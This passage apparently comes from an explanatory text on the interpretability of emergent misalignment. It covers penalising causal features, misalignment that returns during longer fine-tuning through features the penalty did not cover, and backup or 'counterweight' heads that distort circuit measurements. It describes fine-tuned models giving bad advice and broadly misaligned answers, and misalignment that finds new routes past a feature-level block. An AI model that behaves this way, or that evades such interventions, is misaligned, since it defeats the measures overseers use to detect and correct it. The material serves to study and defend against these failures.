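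The models still gave the narrow bad advice almost as often as before, so that advice doesn't depend on these 20 features in the way that the broad misbehaviour does. Soligo and colleagues' penalty had also separated the two, whereas Nadaf's removal of a persona subspace had prevented both. The broad misbehaviour didn't depend on any single feature. As Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised more of the 20, misalignment fell sharply at about 13, but the three features added just before the drop did little by themselves.

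### How the misalignment came back

With longer training, misalignment returned even under strong penalties. After two passes through the data with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not come back. In Nadaf's edited model, by contrast, the persona had re-formed in its old directions.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the layers after layer 20 had learned a way around the block. Misalignment also returned when they froze those layers, so changes there were not necessary. They also replaced the layer-20 activation of every generated token with the original model's activation for the same text. The misaligned answers disappeared, and none of the answers were incoherent. This intervention is blunt because it undoes almost everything that fine-tuning changed in the first 20 layers for those tokens, but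 it does show that the later layers could not produce the misalignment without some signal that reached them through layer 20.

They then searched the relapsed model for causal features and found a new set of 20. Steering with these was, on average, about 60% as effective as steering with the original set. Penalising 100 features from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. The most likely explanation is that the early layers learned to express misalignment through features that the first penalty didn't cover.

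In the runs with frozen later layers, those layers were unchanged from the original chat model, yet they turned a different pattern at layer 20 into misaligned answers. They may contain one process that responds to several patterns, much as three dissimilar refusal vectors fed nearly the same circuit. Alternatively, the new pattern may have reached different circuits that produce equally bad answers. A single misalignment score can't distinguish these possibilities, so the relapse shows only that the blocked features were one of at least two ways to trigger misaligned answers.

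### Backup behaviour

A model can also make up for a missing part without any training. When researchers disable a component, later components often change their output and restore some of the lost effect, as the backup heads did in the name-copying task. This is called backup behaviour, or self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it in factual recall, where disabling one attention layer made another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using the 2% of a million tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect. For example, if a head directly adds 2.0 logits to a score and removing it lowers that score by 1.2, later components have replaced 40% of its contribution.

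Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new switches on in such cases. Suppose one component adds 3.0 logits to the right answer and a later one, which reads it, always subtracts a third as much. The net effect is 2.0. When a researcher resets the first component to zero, the 3.0 disappears, but so does the subtraction of 1.0. The later component seems to have come to the rescue, although it has followed the same rule throughout. They call such a component a counterweight and describe it by a straight line:

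$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier component's signal, not the penalty it was in the previous formula. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite answer. $E_r$ is the later component's contribution to the answer, $\text{own}_r$ is the part of that contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight.

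Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four chat models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths in between, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The linear fit holds only within the signal's natural range. They had chosen the directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other directions.

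Some heads also seem to counteract traits. Kim and Choi found that these heads read the same stored information as the heads that promote the trait, and that patching them raised the push towards the trait's name to between 103% and 127% of its usual size. They also found that the routes from the system prompt to the answer were redundant. Blocking any one route left 91 to 100% of the trait's effect, but blocking all of them left 19%.

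### How backup distorts the count

Backup heads, which compensate when another component is disabled, can make a shared computation look like separate circuits. Suppose a persona feature adds 2.0 logits each to cold tone, illegal advice and hostile goals through one component, and backup heads exist only for advice. If a researcher disables the component, tone and goals each lose all 2.0 logits, but the backup heads restore 1.6 for advice, which makes advice appear to have its own circuit.

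Backup heads can also make separate circuits look partly shared. Suppose advice and goals depend on separate circuits of ten components each, and disabling part of either circuit activates the same ten backup heads. A researcher who counts every component that matters after the knockouts would find 20 for each behaviour, ten of them in common. The Jaccard index would be $10/30$, or 33%, although the two circuits share no components in normal operation.

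One safeguard is to hold the later components at their normal values during the knockout, as Kamath and colleagues did with attention heads. This stops them from compensating, but it also blocks any ordinary effect that passes through them, so it measures a different quantity and is best reported alongside the plain knockout. Another is to vary a component's signal gradually, as Ahmad and colleagues did, which can show whether a later component was already counteracting it.

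If a knockout removes too little of a trait's signal, the effect that remains can be mistaken for backup by other components. Kim and Choi found that 86 to 94% of a trait's effect remained when they replaced attention heads' outputs with their averages, 57 to 83% when they used values from other text, and only 38 to 72% when they used the neutral model's values on the same text. Two behaviours can therefore look equally resistant to a knockout because the replacement values were poorly chosen, whether or not they share a circuit.
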